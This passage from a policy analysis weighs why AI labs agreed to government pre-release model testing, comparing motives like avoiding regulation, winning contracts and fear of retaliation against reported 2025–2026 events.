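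The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would also have encouraged the companies to sign, because they might fear similar treatment and because Anthropic's exclusion gave its rivals a chance to win military business. Since OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI now stood out for not having them. Every motive favoured signing in May, so we can't tell from the date alone which ones mattered.

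The Next Web interpreted the agreements partly as a way for companies to "demonstrate cooperation before cooperation becomes compulsion". This is a journalist's reasonable guess, but the article quotes no company that gave this reason.

The threat of a mandate weakened soon after the companies signed. By 13 May, officials had retreated from Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval (Axios, *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Five days later, Axios reported that even officials who supported testing no longer wanted the government to approve models. Trump then postponed signing an order on model reviews after the industry raised last-minute concerns (heise online, *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*). The three companies do not seem to have withdrawn, but the threat weakened for only a few weeks, and withdrawing so soon would have looked bad.

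The period from January 2025 to March 2026 is a better test, because Trump had rescinded Biden's testing order and was promoting light regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with CAISI, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not sign with it until the threat of federal rules returned. The desire to prevent a federal mandate therefore explains the later signers better than it explains OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had another political reason to continue in 2025, since it hoped that accepting federal testing would win it relief from state laws. That reason fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53.

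### What would tell the motives apart?

Labs with different motives should behave differently once some of the reasons to cooperate disappear. The table shows, for each motive, what a lab would do if it had no other, and the last row gives the most relevant evidence.

| Motive | The threat of regulation fades | Results are secret | No contract is at stake | Testing delays a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
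| Avoiding blame and regulation | Cooperates less | Cooperates if it can prove it took part | Cooperates | Accepts only a short delay |
| Gaining expertise | Cooperates | Cooperates if it sees the results | Cooperates | Offers an earlier version |
| Winning contracts | Cooperates | Cooperates | Loses interest | Accepts if the contract is worth more |
| Sincere concern | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Accepts if the danger is serious |
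| Helping sales | Cooperates | Loses interest | Cooperates | Resists |
| Copying rivals | Does what they do | Does what they do | Does what they do | Does what they do |
| Fear of retaliation | Cooperates while officials can punish it | Cooperates | Cooperates | Accepts |
| **What happened** | OpenAI and Anthropic kept cooperating in 2025 | Labs accepted a secret framework in August 2026 | Anthropic kept its CAISI agreement after the Pentagon cut it off | OpenAI accepted a 13-day limited launch of GPT-5.6 |

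Sales alone would not explain why labs joined a framework that keeps so much secret. Wanting government contracts is also a poor explanation, by itself, for what Anthropic did after February, although the company may have hoped to win its government business back.

Sincere concern and fear are harder to separate because either could lead a lab to accept a delay. It would help to know whether labs accept delays that no official has requested. OpenAI did when it slowed down Astra in August, but its own tests prompted the decision, so the case is better evidence of its concern for safety than of its reasons for accepting government testing. If labs act out of fear, they should also cooperate less with governments that cannot hurt them. The labs' work with the UK institute is evidence against this, while Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 is evidence for it.

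Internal documents or testimony could settle more of this, but few are public. Anthropic's California lawsuit revealed emails, government memos and sworn statements, mostly about military contracts. They refer to a leaked memo that Amodei reportedly sent his staff on 27 February. In it, he dismissed the protections in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its support for AI regulation. The memo suggests that Amodei took much the same position in private as in public, though he was also trying to persuade his employees. It does not explain why Anthropic agreed to government testing in August 2024.

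OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom is more informative about testing, because in it the company asked for relief from state rules in return for a federal agreement. But OpenAI wrote the letter a year after first agreeing to be tested, so it is better evidence of how the company hoped to use its agreement than of why it signed.
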